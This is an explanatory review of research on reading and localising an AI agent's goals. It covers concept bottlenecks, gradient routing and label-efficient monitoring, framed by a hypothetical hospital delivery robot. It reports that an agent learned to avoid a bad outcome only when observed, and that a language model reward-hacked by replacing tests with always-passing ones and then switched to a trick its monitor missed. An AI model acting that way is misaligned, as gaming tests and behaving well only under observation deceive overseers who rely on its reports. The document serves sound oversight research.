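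The main measure was how far the robot got through a job before its first wrong choice. It averaged 95% for both putting away fruit and snacks and pouring a cola, 85% for heating bread and 37% for making coffee. The robot did much worse on all four jobs when the labels came from CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a text. Although objects, positions and lighting varied, the arm, camera and jobs were the same in training and testing, so a robot that works all over a hospital would probably need more labels.

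The concept layer in *ConceptTree* also learns from the correct next step, so its training can reward leakage, unlike LICORICE's. Wen and colleagues did not measure leakage. When they raised the weight of the next-step loss from 0 to 1, choosing the best tree depth for each weight, the coffee score rose from 44% to 80%, but the cola score fell from 90% to 75%. They suggest that too much weight on this loss can distort the concepts.

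One example would have misled an overseer whose screen rounded values to "yes" or "no". The bread was inside the microwave, and the variable "bread inside microwave" had a value of 0.555, which the screen would have shown as "yes". But the tree had learned a threshold of 0.578, so it treated the value as "no" and chose to open the microwave instead of closing it.

Other agent methods use machine labels less directly. In *GRAIL* (2026), a language model writes small functions that define relations such as "left", and the agent learns its concepts from these functions. *CDE* (2025) uses object outlines as concepts and treats a vision-language model's output as noisy supervision, so the policy never depends directly on that output.

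Machines can't yet reliably replace people in correcting concepts either. In one of Skirzyński and colleagues' tests with pictures of fictional robots, an ordinary bottleneck was right 84.5% of the time without help. Correcting every concept it was unsure of raised its accuracy to 92.0% with perfect answers and 86.0% with an expert's, but lowered it to 83.6% with a language model's.

Concepts can also be trained without human labels. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent in a team a few unlabelled concept slots and trains the slots to hold enough information to reconstruct what the agent observes. This ties the slots to the agent's surroundings, but the training also favours carrying as much information as possible, the opposite of a minimal concept bottleneck, and someone still has to work out what each slot means afterwards.

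### Why concept accuracy looks good with few labels

Classifier experiments show more clearly what happens as label density falls. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, trained three kinds of bird classifier with 100%, 20% and 10% of the concept labels. The third kind is a bottleneck with an added penalty that sorts the network's image filters into groups that respond alike. All figures are percentages.

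| Model | Concept accuracy: all labels | 20% | 10% | Species accuracy: all labels | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 90.8 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 65.3 | 24.1 | 10.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 68.8 | 60.7 | 59.4 |
| Bottleneck with grouped filters | 90.6 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 68.7 | 63.7 | 63.5 |

When the ordinary bottleneck's concept accuracy dropped from 90.8% to 85.5%, it lost about half of its advantage over a model that always answers "no". Such a model would score about 80%, because only about a fifth of the values in the usual set of 112 bird concepts are "yes".

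The collapse in species accuracy is harder to explain. With fewer labels, a jointly trained model can be penalized less for encoding hidden information, so one might expect it to keep naming species well while its concepts deteriorated. Every figure comes from a single training run, so the collapse may reflect a failed run. Huang and colleagues credit the other two models' better results to filters that respond consistently to one concept. But the embedding model's vectors can also hold a lot of information that no label covers, and Huang and colleagues did not measure leakage directly.

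Accuracy was even more misleading for medical images. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each unlabelled image a provisional label, averaged from the most similar labelled images. On skin photographs, the model got 88.3% of the concepts right with 10% of the labels and 90.4% with all of them. But its concept AUC, where 50% is chance, was 54.6% with 10% of the labels and only 62.3% with all of them. With 1% of the labels, accuracy was still 86.1% but the AUC was 50.5%, so the model could hardly tell images with a skin sign from those without it.

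A rarely used destination creates the same problem. If the robot heads for the charger on 5% of its trips, a variable stuck at "not the charger" is 95% accurate. The hospital should therefore report errors separately for each destination.

Yang and colleagues did not measure leakage either. In one test on ultrasound scans, they set every concept with a score above 0.1 to zero, and diagnostic accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.4%. This shows that the diagnosis depends on the concept variables, but the useful information in them could be the concepts themselves or something else.

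*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring hidden information when labels are sparse. The study used expert labels for 340 images, between 0.7% and 7% of the training images in four collections. A pretrained vision model placed similar images near each other, and a Gaussian process spread the experts' labels to nearby images. On photographs of faces, this gave a concept F₁ of 0.69. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.60 with the same number of labelled images and 0.77 with every training image labelled. The best model with only machine labels scored 0.58.

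They also measured disentanglement, which is 1 if each variable is informative about only one concept. On the faces, it was 0.40 with 340 labelled images and 0.75 for the fully labelled bottleneck. The variables learned from few labels were fairly accurate but still contained a lot of information about each other's concepts. Some of the gap may reflect less accurate concepts, and there was no gap on photographs of skin lesions. Disentanglement also doesn't measure information about the task that belongs to no labelled concept.

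Such information may explain why the model trained on machine labels scored 0.99 on classifying gender even though it scored 0.58 on the face concepts. In their 2025 comparison of models trained on machine labels, Debole and colleagues had already found that many gave correct answers using poor concepts.

### The labels needed to check a readout

To measure how accurate the destination variable is, the hospital needs a separate set of labels for randomly chosen moments. It can't use the training labels because g has already learned from them, and because LICORICE picks states that are difficult for its networks and not typical of the robot's work.

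Suppose the variable is wrong at a share p of all moments. The chance that n independent random labels reveal no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To show that the error rate is below 1%, the hospital needs 299 random labels with no errors, or 473 if it allows one error. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 labels with no errors. Checking one variable to within 1% therefore takes about as many labelled states as LICORICE needed to teach all of DoorKey's concepts.

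These numbers assume that the labeled moments are independent. Readings from the same trip are not independent, so the safest approach is to label one random moment from each of 2,995 trips.

The labels must also be more accurate than the standard they are meant to check. If the annotators are wrong 1% of the time, a perfect variable will seem to make about 30 errors in 2,995 trips. If a machine annotator also supplied the training labels, the check could miss real errors, because g may have learned the annotator's mistakes and both would then give the same wrong destination.

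Rare goals are the hardest to check. If the robot pursues some goal in one episode out of 1,000, then 3,000 random labels from different episodes will contain about three cases of it, with a 5% chance of none. A variable that never displayed this goal would still be right in 99.9% of episodes. Even if a variable was right in all three cases, the hospital could only be 95% confident that its error rate for this goal was below 63%. To get that figure below 1%, the hospital would need 299 error-free cases, or about 299,000 random labels.

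Looking for the rare cases directly would take much less labelling. The hospital could run the battery down on purpose, or search the logs for trips that ended at the loading bay, and label 299 of those. But staged trips may differ from real ones, and the logs don't record where an interrupted trip was heading. Labelling only the trips where the screen showed "loading bay" would reveal false alarms but miss trips where the robot was heading there and the screen showed "pharmacy".

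## Using few labels to fix where a goal is stored

An accurate destination variable is little help to the overseer if the robot steers by a second copy of the destination stored elsewhere in its network. LICORICE avoids this because its f receives only the concepts. Most networks have no such bottleneck, and hybrid models have a path around it. Several recent methods therefore use labels to control which part of the network learns a concept. Most of these methods were designed to delete the concept afterwards, whereas an overseer wants to read it, but both tasks require knowing where it is.

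### Diamonds and ghosts

During training, backpropagation calculates a gradient for each weight in the network, which determines how far and in which direction the weight changes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies these gradients by masks that depend on each example's label. A mask of zero stops an example from changing a part of the network, although that part still helps compute the output. This method could let trips labelled "charger" change only one module of the robot's network, while unlabelled trips change all of it.

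They tested the idea on an agent in a 5-by-5 grid. Two squares, DIAMOND and GHOST, appear at random places, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one of them or after 32 steps. The designers want it to go to DIAMOND. At the start of each episode, each of these two squares comes under oversight with probability p. If the agent ends on a square under oversight, the training feedback identifies which one it was. If it ends on the other kind, the feedback shows only that the agent reached one of the two.

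The policy's input contains more information than the reward. It includes the positions of both squares and which of them are under oversight, so the policy can learn to behave well only where someone is checking. Ordinary training gave a reward of −1 for reaching GHOST under oversight and +1 for reaching a square in any other case. The agent learned to avoid GHOST when it was under oversight, and to go to it when it was not under oversight and was closer than DIAMOND.

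In the routed version, the reward is 1 for reaching either square, whether or not it is under oversight. The label only decides which part of the policy learns from the episode. The policy contains two experts, E_D for DIAMOND and E_G for GHOST, which are small networks that each see the whole state. A third network, the gate Γ, outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix:

h(s) = Γ(s) × E_D(s) + (1 − Γ(s)) × E_G(s).

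A final layer turns h into probabilities for the four moves. After an episode that ends on DIAMOND under oversight, training uses the same mix with parts of it frozen:

h(s) = sg[Γ(s)] × E_D(s) + sg[(1 − Γ(s)) × E_G(s)].

The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant when training calculates the update. Only the expert E_D learns from this episode, and a separate loss pushes the gate towards 1. An episode that ends on GHOST under oversight does the reverse. All other episodes update both experts and the gate as usual. After training, the experimenters fix the gate at 1, which switches off the GHOST expert.

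With only 1% oversight, the resulting agent already did usefully well. At 5%, it did about as well as the two alternatives did at 30%, though they were still weak at that level. One alternative was the ordinary training described above. The other trained only on episodes with a known outcome, and it failed to learn the best route to DIAMOND with less than 40% oversight. The alternatives' scores rose with oversight largely because more oversight also covered more of the test squares.

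The routed agent also never learned to walk around a GHOST on the shortest path to DIAMOND, because its reward treated both squares alike. A comparison agent that could see every outcome, but trained on only a tenth of the episodes, needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent at 10% oversight. It then scored about 0.2 higher than the routed agent, on a scale where reaching DIAMOND is worth 1.

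An oversight level of 1% is a low label density, but it still takes many labels. Training ran for 328 million steps, which is at least 10 million episodes, so 1% comes to about 100,000 labelled episodes, far more than LICORICE used. The hospital could still collect this kind of label, since the robot's log records where each trip ended.

Someone monitoring the agent could use the gate as a readout of its goal. Cloud and colleagues suggest that developers could detect when a model uses a capability by watching whether the module that holds it becomes strongly active. But in their gridworld test, they set the gate by hand and measured where the agent went. This is evidence that the gate can control the goal, but the test didn't measure how often the gate's own value correctly predicts the agent's destination.

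The gate and the routing were both necessary. When the experimenters fixed the gate at 0.5 throughout training, the experts specialised early, but on average the specialisation faded. With a gate but no routing, the experts did not specialise reliably.

### Why unlabelled episodes might follow the labelled ones

The experts stay specialised even though nearly all the episodes at 1% oversight update both of them. Cloud and colleagues call the proposed explanation absorption. The labelled examples first create useful features in the chosen module, and these features then reduce the error on similar unlabelled examples. With less error left to correct, training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

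A made-up case shows what this requires. Suppose the robot's tendency to turn towards the charger is the sum of two weights, a inside the charger module and b outside it. Both start at zero, and training pushes their sum towards 1. Labelled charger trips change only a, and unlabelled ones change a and b equally. If a share q of the charger trips have labels and the trips come in random order, training ends with

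a = 1 / (2 − q) and b = (1 − q) / (2 − q).

With labels on 5% of the trips, a is 0.51 and b is 0.49, so almost half of the tendency is outside the module and would remain if the module were deleted. If all the labelled trips come first, a reaches 1 before the unlabelled trips begin, which leaves no error to correct, so b stays at zero. Few labels are therefore enough only if a gets ahead of b early or if a small lead grows by itself. A lead can grow in a real network because the weights leading out of a unit that already responds strongly get larger gradients.

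The module must also be active when the network processes unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared routing with DEMix, an older design in which only one expert per layer processes each example. They trained small language models on children's stories and tried to remove what the models had learned about trees and forests. When some tree stories had no label, deleting the DEMix expert for tree stories did not remove this knowledge. Routing removed more of it than leaving the labelled stories out of training did, but it also made the model perform worse on other stories.

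Absorption can also make a concept broader than its label. In a 303-million-parameter language model, the team routed a single word, "California", to one of the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, which the team had not routed. This helps when the aim is to remove a whole topic using a few labels, but a readout needs more precision. If "heading for the charger" absorbed every trip to the basement, the screen would show "charger" whenever the robot went down to collect linen.

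### How much spreads outside the chosen region

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much a model learns outside the region meant for a concept. They trained a language model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, and reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish. Their method, selective gradient masking, handles three kinds of text differently:

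- Text labelled as Spanish changes only the reserved part.
- Text labelled as English passes through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

After training, they deleted the reserved part, measured how well the model still predicted Spanish, and looked up how much Spanish an ordinary model would have needed to predict it equally well. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is 0.007 times the unlabelled amount. This ratio stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Leaving only the labelled Spanish out of training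 would give a ratio of 1, because the model would learn normally from the unlabelled Spanish.

Shilov and colleagues call this ratio leakage, but it measures the opposite of leakage in a concept bottleneck, where unrelated information gets into the concept's region. The ratio measures only information about the concept that ends up outside its region, which for an overseer is a possible side channel. Even a ratio of 0.007 may be too high for a goal. The Spanish in 965,000 tokens is only a small part of the language, but a robot's choice between a few destinations takes only a few bits, so a second copy of the goal would fit easily into the information outside the region.

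Labels were not scarce in these runs either. In the range with low ratios, at least 60% of the Spanish and a quarter of the English had them. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested labels on as little as half the training data, in a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With the modules for unwanted topics deleted, the model predicted text on those topics about as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. When they instead removed the labelled text from the training data, the figure was 85%. The 60% overstates how much knowledge of the topics survived, because part of it is general knowledge that helps with any topic. Their larger tests, with up to 5 billion parameters, used complete labels.

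Wrong or imprecise labels also harmed masking less than filtering. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using one automatic label per article. Such labels miss the biology in many articles on medicine or chemistry. Masking removed more biology than a strict filter that left out all biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles, and it preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring fields. It slowed general learning by about 5%. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of retraining, as many as after the strict filter, compared with 50 after a method that suppresses knowledge once training has finished.

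These results fit the absorption hypothesis but don't prove it. To test it more directly, the same team measured the size of the gradients in a model already trained on perfectly labelled text. Spanish text mainly updated the reserved part, as the hypothesis predicts. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages, slightly larger from English. The team suggests that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size. Roland and colleagues also favour the absorption hypothesis but haven't tested it directly.

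### A monitor with blind spots

All of this concerns knowledge, and a goal may behave differently. The closest test so far is in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a method called GRAFT to address reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in ways the developers didn't intend. GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons, called adapters, to a trained language model. Attempts that a monitor flags as hacks train only the "forget" adapter, while all other attempts train both. The developers delete the forget adapter before they deploy the model.

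In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target and submit its solution with the code that tests it. The monitor detected only one form of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When a flag reduced the reward, the model stopped doing this and instead removed the rule that it must use each number exactly once, in about 26% of its attempts. Like the agent that went to unobserved ghosts, it had learned what the overseer could see. Under GRAFT, the monitor doesn't affect the reward. The complete model cheated openly in up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, it cheated in 1.6%, less than the 4.7% before this training began.

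The undetected tricks never became common under GRAFT, so this experiment can't show that the forget adapter absorbed them. The model already earned its reward through the trick the monitor could detect, so training put little pressure on it to find another. In some smaller environments, the model used undetected tricks throughout training, and deleting the adapter suppressed those too.

A test with fixed training data gives stronger evidence that few labels can be enough. Half of the recorded attempts at programming tasks contained hacks, and the team labelled a fifth of those. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on all the attempts, deleted its forget adapter and then explicitly asked it to cheat. It cheated on none of 99 new tasks, even though both adapters had been active while it learned from the unlabelled hacks. When the team instead trained both adapters on everything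 and deleted one, the model cheated on about 80% of the tasks. However, they ran the training only once per method, and they chose the labelled hacks at random, whereas a real monitor misses particular kinds of hack, which is harder to compensate for.

Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests, the gradients didn't separate between the two adapters as strongly as in the Spanish model. They offer another explanation, which they call inoculation. If the forget adapter already makes a hack likely, the model has little left to learn from another example of it, so the other adapter changes less. The difference matters if the hospital wants to read the goal module rather than delete it. Inoculation could keep hacking out of the other adapter without making the forget adapter a reliable sign of which trick the model is using.

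### Anchoring red

The methods so far assign a concept to a module with many units. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) assigns it to a single direction. The system is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The inputs are colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue. The network compresses each colour x to a vector z with four or five coordinates, scaled to length 1, and then produces the reconstruction y.

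Training was meant to store "red" on the first coordinate, in the direction v = (1, 0, 0, …). The training loss is a weighted sum of several losses.

| Loss | Formula | Colours it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ‖x − y‖² | all |
| Separation | average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs | all |
| Anchor | 1 − z · v | those labelled "red" |
| Repulsion from the coordinate | z₁² | all |
| Repulsion from the opposite direction | max(0, −z · v) | all |

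The separation loss spreads the colours out. Its high exponent makes it affect only pairs that lie almost on the same line. The anchor loss is zero when a labelled colour points exactly along v. It is the only loss in the table that needs labels.

An average of 83 labels among 96,064 training samples, or under 0.1%, was enough to place red in the intended position. The labels were also unreliable by design, since even pure red received its label only 8% of the time. But the samples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of just 512 colours, so each colour appeared almost 190 times. Relative to the number of distinct colours, the labels were much less sparse than the percentage suggests.

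The first version had no repulsion losses. Deleting the first coordinate by setting its weights to zero raised the reconstruction error for red by 0.33, about as much as replacing red with a random colour would. It also raised the error for cyan by 0.34. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had stored it at the other end of the same coordinate. The losses didn't prevent this, because the labels only attracted red to one end.

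A goal readout could leak in the same way. A "charger" variable could be near 1 on trips to the charger, −1 on trips to the loading bay and 0 otherwise, while the screen correctly showed "not the charger" for both −1 and 0.

With the repulsion losses, deleting the coordinate raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the error for cyan unchanged to two decimal places. The new version also had five coordinates instead of four and a different arrangement of layers, so the extra coordinate may have helped. It was also less reliable. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks of each kind and reported one, chosen mainly for how selectively the intervention affected red. They measured selectivity as R², the share of the variation in error that a colour's similarity to red explains. The chosen network scored 0.98 after deletion, while the 60 runs averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15.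 Choosing a run this way requires knowing how similar every test colour is to red, which takes many more labels than the 83 used in training.

They also had to change the loss weights during training on a hand-tuned schedule, and found no fixed weights that worked well. For larger models, they leave open how many labels a more complicated concept would need, and whether a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, could route information around the anchored direction.

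### Keeping everything else out

A few labels can attract a concept to a chosen place because they only need to provide examples of that concept. Nobody can label everything else the network might store there, so keeping the place clear requires another method. The repulsion losses do this for colours by acting on every sample, regardless of what it is.

Gradient routing needs something similar. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder to store the handwritten digits 0 to 4 in one half of its code and 5 to 9 in the other. Although every image had a label, routing alone did not separate the halves cleanly, because features that describe one set of digits also describe the other. A clean split required a heavy penalty on the size of the whole code, for all images. GRAFT has no such penalty, and Ward and colleagues suspect that useful skills not covered by the forget adapter's label sometimes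 end up in the adapter and are lost with it.

The hospital could apply a repulsion loss to every step of every trip without an annotator. The penalty in a minimal concept bottleneck needs the concept's true value at each step, but repulsion can do without it because most colours aren't red, so pushing all of them away from the coordinate is nearly always correct. Repulsion might suit "heading for the charger" if only 5% of trips go there. It probably wouldn't suit "heading for the pharmacy" if half of them do, because the loss would then push in the wrong direction half the time.

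The network can still use small values as a code despite the repulsion, because a value of 0.1 on the reserved coordinate is penalized only a hundredth as much as a value of 1. Fraser and Wielopolski's deletion test could miss this code if the network also stored the same information elsewhere, because deleting the coordinate then wouldn't damage the reconstruction. In their schedule, the repulsion also fell almost to zero halfway through training, so little prevented other information from returning to the coordinate during the second half. A robot's training could continue for much longer than their 1,500 steps, so the hospital would need to keep the repulsion on throughout, and still round the variable or add noise to it.

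## Testing whether decisions depend on the reported goal

Labels can make the robot's destination variable accurate and determine its location in the network, but the robot may still steer by something else. To test whether it does, engineers have to change something inside the robot and watch where it goes. They can do this in four ways, each of which rules out a different failure.

| Test | What the engineers do | What a pass rules out |
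|---|---|---|
| Correction | Set a wrong value to the true one and see whether the robot does its job better | The robot ignores the variable |
| Redirection | Set "charger" on a trip to the pharmacy and see whether the robot turns round | The variable affects the robot, but not its choice of destination |
| Comparison | Also send the robot to the charger in the ordinary way, and compare the two trips | The edit produces behaviour that the robot would not show if it really had that goal |
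| Holding | Keep the variable at "pharmacy" while changing the parcel, the battery level and the camera image | The changed information reaches the choice of destination by another path |

Only the holding test checks directly for side channels. A robot that follows its destination variable except when its camera picks up the charger's green light would pass the other three tests if nobody ran them near the light. All four results apply only to the situations the engineers tried.

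### Correcting wrong values

Ye and colleagues ran a correction test on four of the games in which they had trained agents with few labels. They first corrupted the concepts, changing each one at random with a probability of 0.2 in three games and adding random noise in PixelCartPole. The reward fell considerably. It recovered as they restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the concept that helped most on its own.

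In these agents f receives only the concepts, so it had to depend on them in some way. The test also shows that f works well with true values, which isn't guaranteed. For example, the robot that learned to undo a consistent swap of wards 5 and 6 would go to the wrong ward if somebody corrected the screen. But the gain from removing the artificial noise could easily hide a small loss from replacing g's own estimates with true values.

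*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* used more realistic mistakes. It stopped training policies and concept networks early, then corrected a random subset of their concepts. The reward after correction depended on which concepts the designers had chosen. When the paper's method had picked the concepts for their relevance to decisions, the reward was 87% higher than with any alternative set in a grid game and 40% higher in CartPole, but only 4% higher in Pong and 0.5% higher in Boxing. If a correction doesn't help, the concept may not matter for the task.

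Editing itself can also change a model's output. Skirzyński and colleagues tested for this on their pictures of fictional robots by "correcting" concepts to the values the model had already predicted. No concept changed, so accuracy should have stayed the same.

| Model | Change in accuracy with the model's own values | With the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0% | +25.4% |
| Concept embedding model | −16.4% | +18.0% |
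| Probabilistic model | −15.3% | +3.2% |

The true values helped the probabilistic model a lot, but the editing procedure hurt its performance almost as much, so the last column alone makes it look as if the model hardly uses its concepts. An engineer at the hospital should run the same control by overwriting "pharmacy" with "pharmacy" and checking that the robot carries on as before.

When the concept is a goal, a correction can also improve performance even though the variable was already right. If the robot misreads an order for ward 5 and the screen correctly shows its goal as "ward 6", setting the variable to "ward 5" gets the parcel to the right place. The edit replaces a true report of the robot's goal with a better goal. The improvement therefore shows that the porters can steer the robot through the variable, but not that the variable was wrong before.

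### Setting a different goal

A redirection test needs a prediction of what the agent should do after the edit. Without one, it shows only that the edit had an effect. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent that assigns each position a concept from a numbered set and uses it to choose a move. In 500 positions, the experimenters replaced the assigned concept with each of five others. The move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 edits. This is clear evidence that the concept affects the move, but it doesn't show whether the new move suited the new concept.

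The same study replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a chosen concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4% of positions, this reduced the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For three others it lowered the win rate by 7 to 9 percentage points, and for the remaining 60 by less than 5 points each. So an agent can have dozens of concepts, of which only a few have much effect on whether it wins.

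Sun and colleagues fixed single concepts in their team-playing agents at 0 or 1 for whole games. The team normally won every game. With one concept fixed at 0 it won none of ten games, and with the same concept fixed at 1 it won three. Two other concepts also gave more wins at 1 than at 0, but always fewer than normal. The team needs these variables to vary, but fixing any variable that carries useful information would make the team win less at either value, so these results don't show what the values mean.

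Two recent studies made more specific predictions about systems trained without concept labels. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets. They trained small probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes were much more accurate when given the agent's internal activity than when given only the board, and their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers changed this activity to represent a different route, they could get the agent to form and carry out the new plan.

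Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a 32-billion-parameter language model that writes a program from a list of subtasks. They looked for goal information in its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. When 250 of these heads received another program's task description in place of the real one, the model wrote code for the other program's next subtask in about 94% of cases, even in a different programming language. A readout from the heads changed to match in about 90% of cases.

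A harder variant of the test kept the task description unchanged and edited only the heads' information about which subtasks were already finished. The model then skipped to the predicted subtask 57% of the time. The same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen heads caused this about 3% of the time, so a general disturbance can't explain the effect.

### An observer with labelled desires and beliefs

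The most detailed tests of labelled goal variables come from a model that observes an agent, not from the agent's own network. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) presents BDIBottleneck, which predicts where a simulated pedestrian is going. The hospital's equivalent would be a camera system that predicts the robot's destination from its movements. Tests on such a system can show whether its predictions depend on the labelled variables, but not what the robot's own decisions depend on.

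The name refers to the belief-desire-intention framework from philosophy, in which people act on their desires and beliefs. The simulated pedestrians can walk to 24 destinations in six categories, such as food and study. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five destinations are closed. For each walk, the simulator picks a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then a destination in that category that the pedestrian believes is open, and finally a near-shortest path to it.

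BDIBottleneck has three inputs:

- From ten earlier walks it estimates the pedestrian's desires, π̂, as a probability for each destination.
- From these and five recent walks it estimates the beliefs, b̂, as the probability that the pedestrian thinks each destination is open.
- It turns the current walk so far into an unlabelled vector, z.

A small network, the goal head, then predicts the destination from all three:

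goal = f(π̂, b̂, z).

The simulator supplied the true desires, beliefs and destination for all 2,040 training walks, so label density was one.

The study includes a control model with the same labels, losses and input networks as BDIBottleneck. The control's goal head uses the raw vectors behind the desire and belief estimates, not the estimates themselves, so editing the estimates can't change its predictions. Its belief estimates were still as good as BDIBottleneck's, with an F1 of 0.399 on the closed destinations against 0.392. Measuring concept accuracy therefore would not show which model uses its estimates to predict the goal.

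The bottleneck's effect on prediction accuracy is less clear. In the main comparison, BDIBottleneck predicted the right destination for 55.6% of complete walks, against 47.9% for the control. In a follow-up with five training runs of each model, its accuracy was lower than the control's, at 19.6% against 25.3%. Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that BDIBottleneck remains competitive and makes edits possible.

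### Large effects from desires, small ones from beliefs

The redirection test stopped each walk halfway and replaced the desire estimates with a pattern for another category. One pattern was the model's average estimates for pedestrians heading for that category, and it raised the predicted probability of the new category by about 0.15 on average. The other pattern was made by hand, with a quarter of the probability on each of the category's four destinations, and it raised the predicted probability by about 0.34. The effects were similar for pedestrians who were not in the model's training data.

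The larger effect came from the handmade pattern, which was the less natural edit. The model's own estimates are spread over all 24 destinations, so the goal head had hardly ever received a pattern like that. The smaller effect, 0.15, is therefore the better guide to how much the desire channel matters in normal use.

To test beliefs, they marked the pedestrian's actual destination as closed and the others in its category as open. The predicted probability of that destination fell by 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. When they averaged each pedestrian's results first, so that repeated walks didn't count as independent evidence, only the drop for new pedestrians remained clearly significant.

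The belief channel wasn't very accurate. It got 76.1% of the entries right, but always answering "open" would get about 86% right, because so few destinations are closed. Its F1 on the false beliefs was 33.3%. Doering and colleagues point out that always answering "open" scores 0% on that measure. Always answering "closed", though, would score about 24%. During training the F1 had reached 40.4% and then fell. Doering and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing influence of the goal loss, which is the kind of distortion that joint training can cause.

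The goal head also depended little on the belief channel. A version of the model without this channel predicted destinations almost equally well, within one percentage point, whereas removing the desire channel made the predictions much worse. Shuffling the belief estimates between walks hardly changed the predictions, even though the weights from the belief channel into the goal head were about two thirds as large as those from the desire channel. A labelled variable can therefore be connected to the goal head and trained on every example, yet barely affect its predictions.

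This makes sense for the task, since a false belief rarely changes where a pedestrian goes. But an overseer might care most about the rare cases when it does. If the robot wrongly believed that the pharmacy was closed, that belief would explain an otherwise puzzling trip, and an average over all trips would barely reflect how well the model handled that one.

Doering and colleagues also trained with more closed destinations, and the F1 score for closed destinations rose from 0.39 to 0.52. They see this as a sign that a shortage of examples had limited the belief channel. However, the share of closed entries also rose, from 13.5% to 29.8%, which raises the F1 score for always answering "closed" from 0.24 to 0.46. This change could account for most of the improvement. Training with more closed destinations did make the predictions depend more on the belief channel.

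### Comparing an edit with the real goal

The simulator can give a pedestrian the same desire or belief that the researchers wrote into the model, so the model's response can be compared with the pedestrian's behavior. A simulated pedestrian never walks to a destination it believes is closed, so marking a destination as closed should reduce the probability the model assigns it to zero. A drop of 0.015 or 0.024 is in the right direction but much too small, unless the model had already assigned the destination a probability near zero.

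Desire edits also had a larger effect when the model had seen more of the walk. One would expect the opposite from a sensible observer, because someone who has watched a person walk most of the way to the library should give little weight to being told that the person generally prefers food.

In a test of whole trajectories, Doering and colleagues edited a channel halfway through a walk and recorded the model's new prediction. Separately, they gave the simulated pedestrian the same new desire or belief and ran the simulator to get a new destination. The table shows how often the prediction matched that destination, with ranges covering familiar and new pedestrians.

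| Closed destinations in training | Edited channel | Model's first choice matches | Match among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Desires | 9.0–9.5% | 33–36% |
| Few | Beliefs | 8.2–8.9% | 35–37% |
| Many | Desires | 18–22% | 43–47% |
| Many | Beliefs | 6.4–7.7% | 35–37% |

Random guessing among 24 destinations would match 4% of the time with one guess and 21% with five, so the edits affect behaviour to some extent. But after a desire edit, the pedestrian can choose only among the four destinations of the new category, so a model that followed the edit completely would rank all four in its top five. When training included few closed destinations, closing the original one even raised its predicted probability by 0.001 to 0.002.

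Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the test. The first half of the walk leads towards the old destination, and it remains in the model's input, but the simulator doesn't use it when choosing a new destination. To remove this conflict, the researchers generated complete new walks to the new destinations and gave the unedited model the first half of each. The true destination was then among the model's top five in 46% to 59% of cases. The model is evidently weak at this stage of a walk even without edits, so the comparison can't precisely measure how faithful the edits are.

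For a cleaner comparison, a robot's engineers could start two trips from the same place with the same parcel, order the robot to the charger on one, and write "charger" into its variable on the other. They could then compare the routes, stops and arrivals. They would also need to repeat the ordered trip several times to see how much such trips normally vary.

### Holding the reading fixed

BDIBottleneck's ordinary results include a holding test, although Doering and colleagues don't present them as one. The desire and belief estimates come only from earlier walks, so they stay the same throughout the current walk, but the model's accuracy rises from 13.9% after a tenth of the path to 58.5% after nine tenths. All of that improvement comes through z, the unlabelled vector that feeds directly into the goal head.

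An observer should use what it sees, so this is not a defect in BDIBottleneck. In a robot's own policy, however, a direct path from the camera to the choice of destination would be a side channel. The large desire effects would not rule out such a path, because a decision can depend strongly on a labelled variable and also on something else.
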